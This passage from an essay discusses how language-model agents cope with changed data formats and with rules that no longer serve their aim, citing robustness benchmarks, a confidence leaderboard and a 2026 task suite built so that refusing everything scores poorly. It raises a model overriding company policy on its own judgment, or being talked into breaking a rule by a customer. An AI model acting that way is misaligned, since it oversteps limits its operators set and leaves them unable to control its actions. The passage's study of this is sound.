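Language models handle some changes in the data better than rule-based systems do. Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields, reordered records and changed date formats without altering their meaning. Of the 13 systems tested on Princeton's clean airline tasks, nine kept all their accuracy, and the worst kept 72% of its original accuracy. The amiodarone alert, by comparison, stopped working for every new patient when one number changed. A model that read the drug's name in the record would probably have recognised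 the drug.

Such changes do not alter the right answer, so they do not show what a model does when the old answer becomes wrong. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) comes closer to the case of the lavender in the greenhouse, using 96 shop tasks altered so that the model can no longer complete them as requested. Some tasks lack something they require, others make contradictory demands, and the rest have a hidden constraint that the model can discover only by looking up a record. The test also includes an unaltered version of each task, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything.

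A warning would also help, since brittle systems usually fail without one. Princeton's leaderboard measures how often a system is more confident in a task it solved than in one it failed, where guessing would give 50%. The most accurate system scored 68%, and five of the 13 scored below 50%. The evidence shows that changed scenarios cause less trouble when only the format of the data changes. The evidence is much weaker for changes like a new crop or a new use for a drug, and an owner can't count on the model to signal when it can't handle a case.

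### Rules that no longer serve their purpose

None of these tests measures what a model does when the goal shifts. Suppose the airline's managers wrote the rule on certificates to save money, but after a month of storms they care more about keeping customers and have not updated the policy. A model would still pass the test by refusing the certificate, and would fail if it worked out that the managers would now want to issue it and did so. This scoring is right, because most companies would not want a customer-service program to rewrite their policies. But it means a high score is not evidence that a model can recognise when a rule no longer serves its purpose.

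Unlike MYCIN, a language model trained on medical texts has probably learned the reason for the tetracycline rule. Given that rule and the case of the dying six-year-old, it could point out that stained teeth matter far less than the child's life. But it could also find a plausible reason to break a rule it should follow, and a customer who wants a refund has an incentive to suggest one. When a rule seems to conflict with its aim, it would be safer for the model to report the conflict to someone who can authorize an exception. Researchers could test this by keeping the rules fixed, changing the stated aim, and counting the conflicts the model correctly reports and its false alarms.

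However, knowing the usual reasons would not have helped with the insulin target, because a model trained on the medical literature of 2005 would have learned the arguments for that target.
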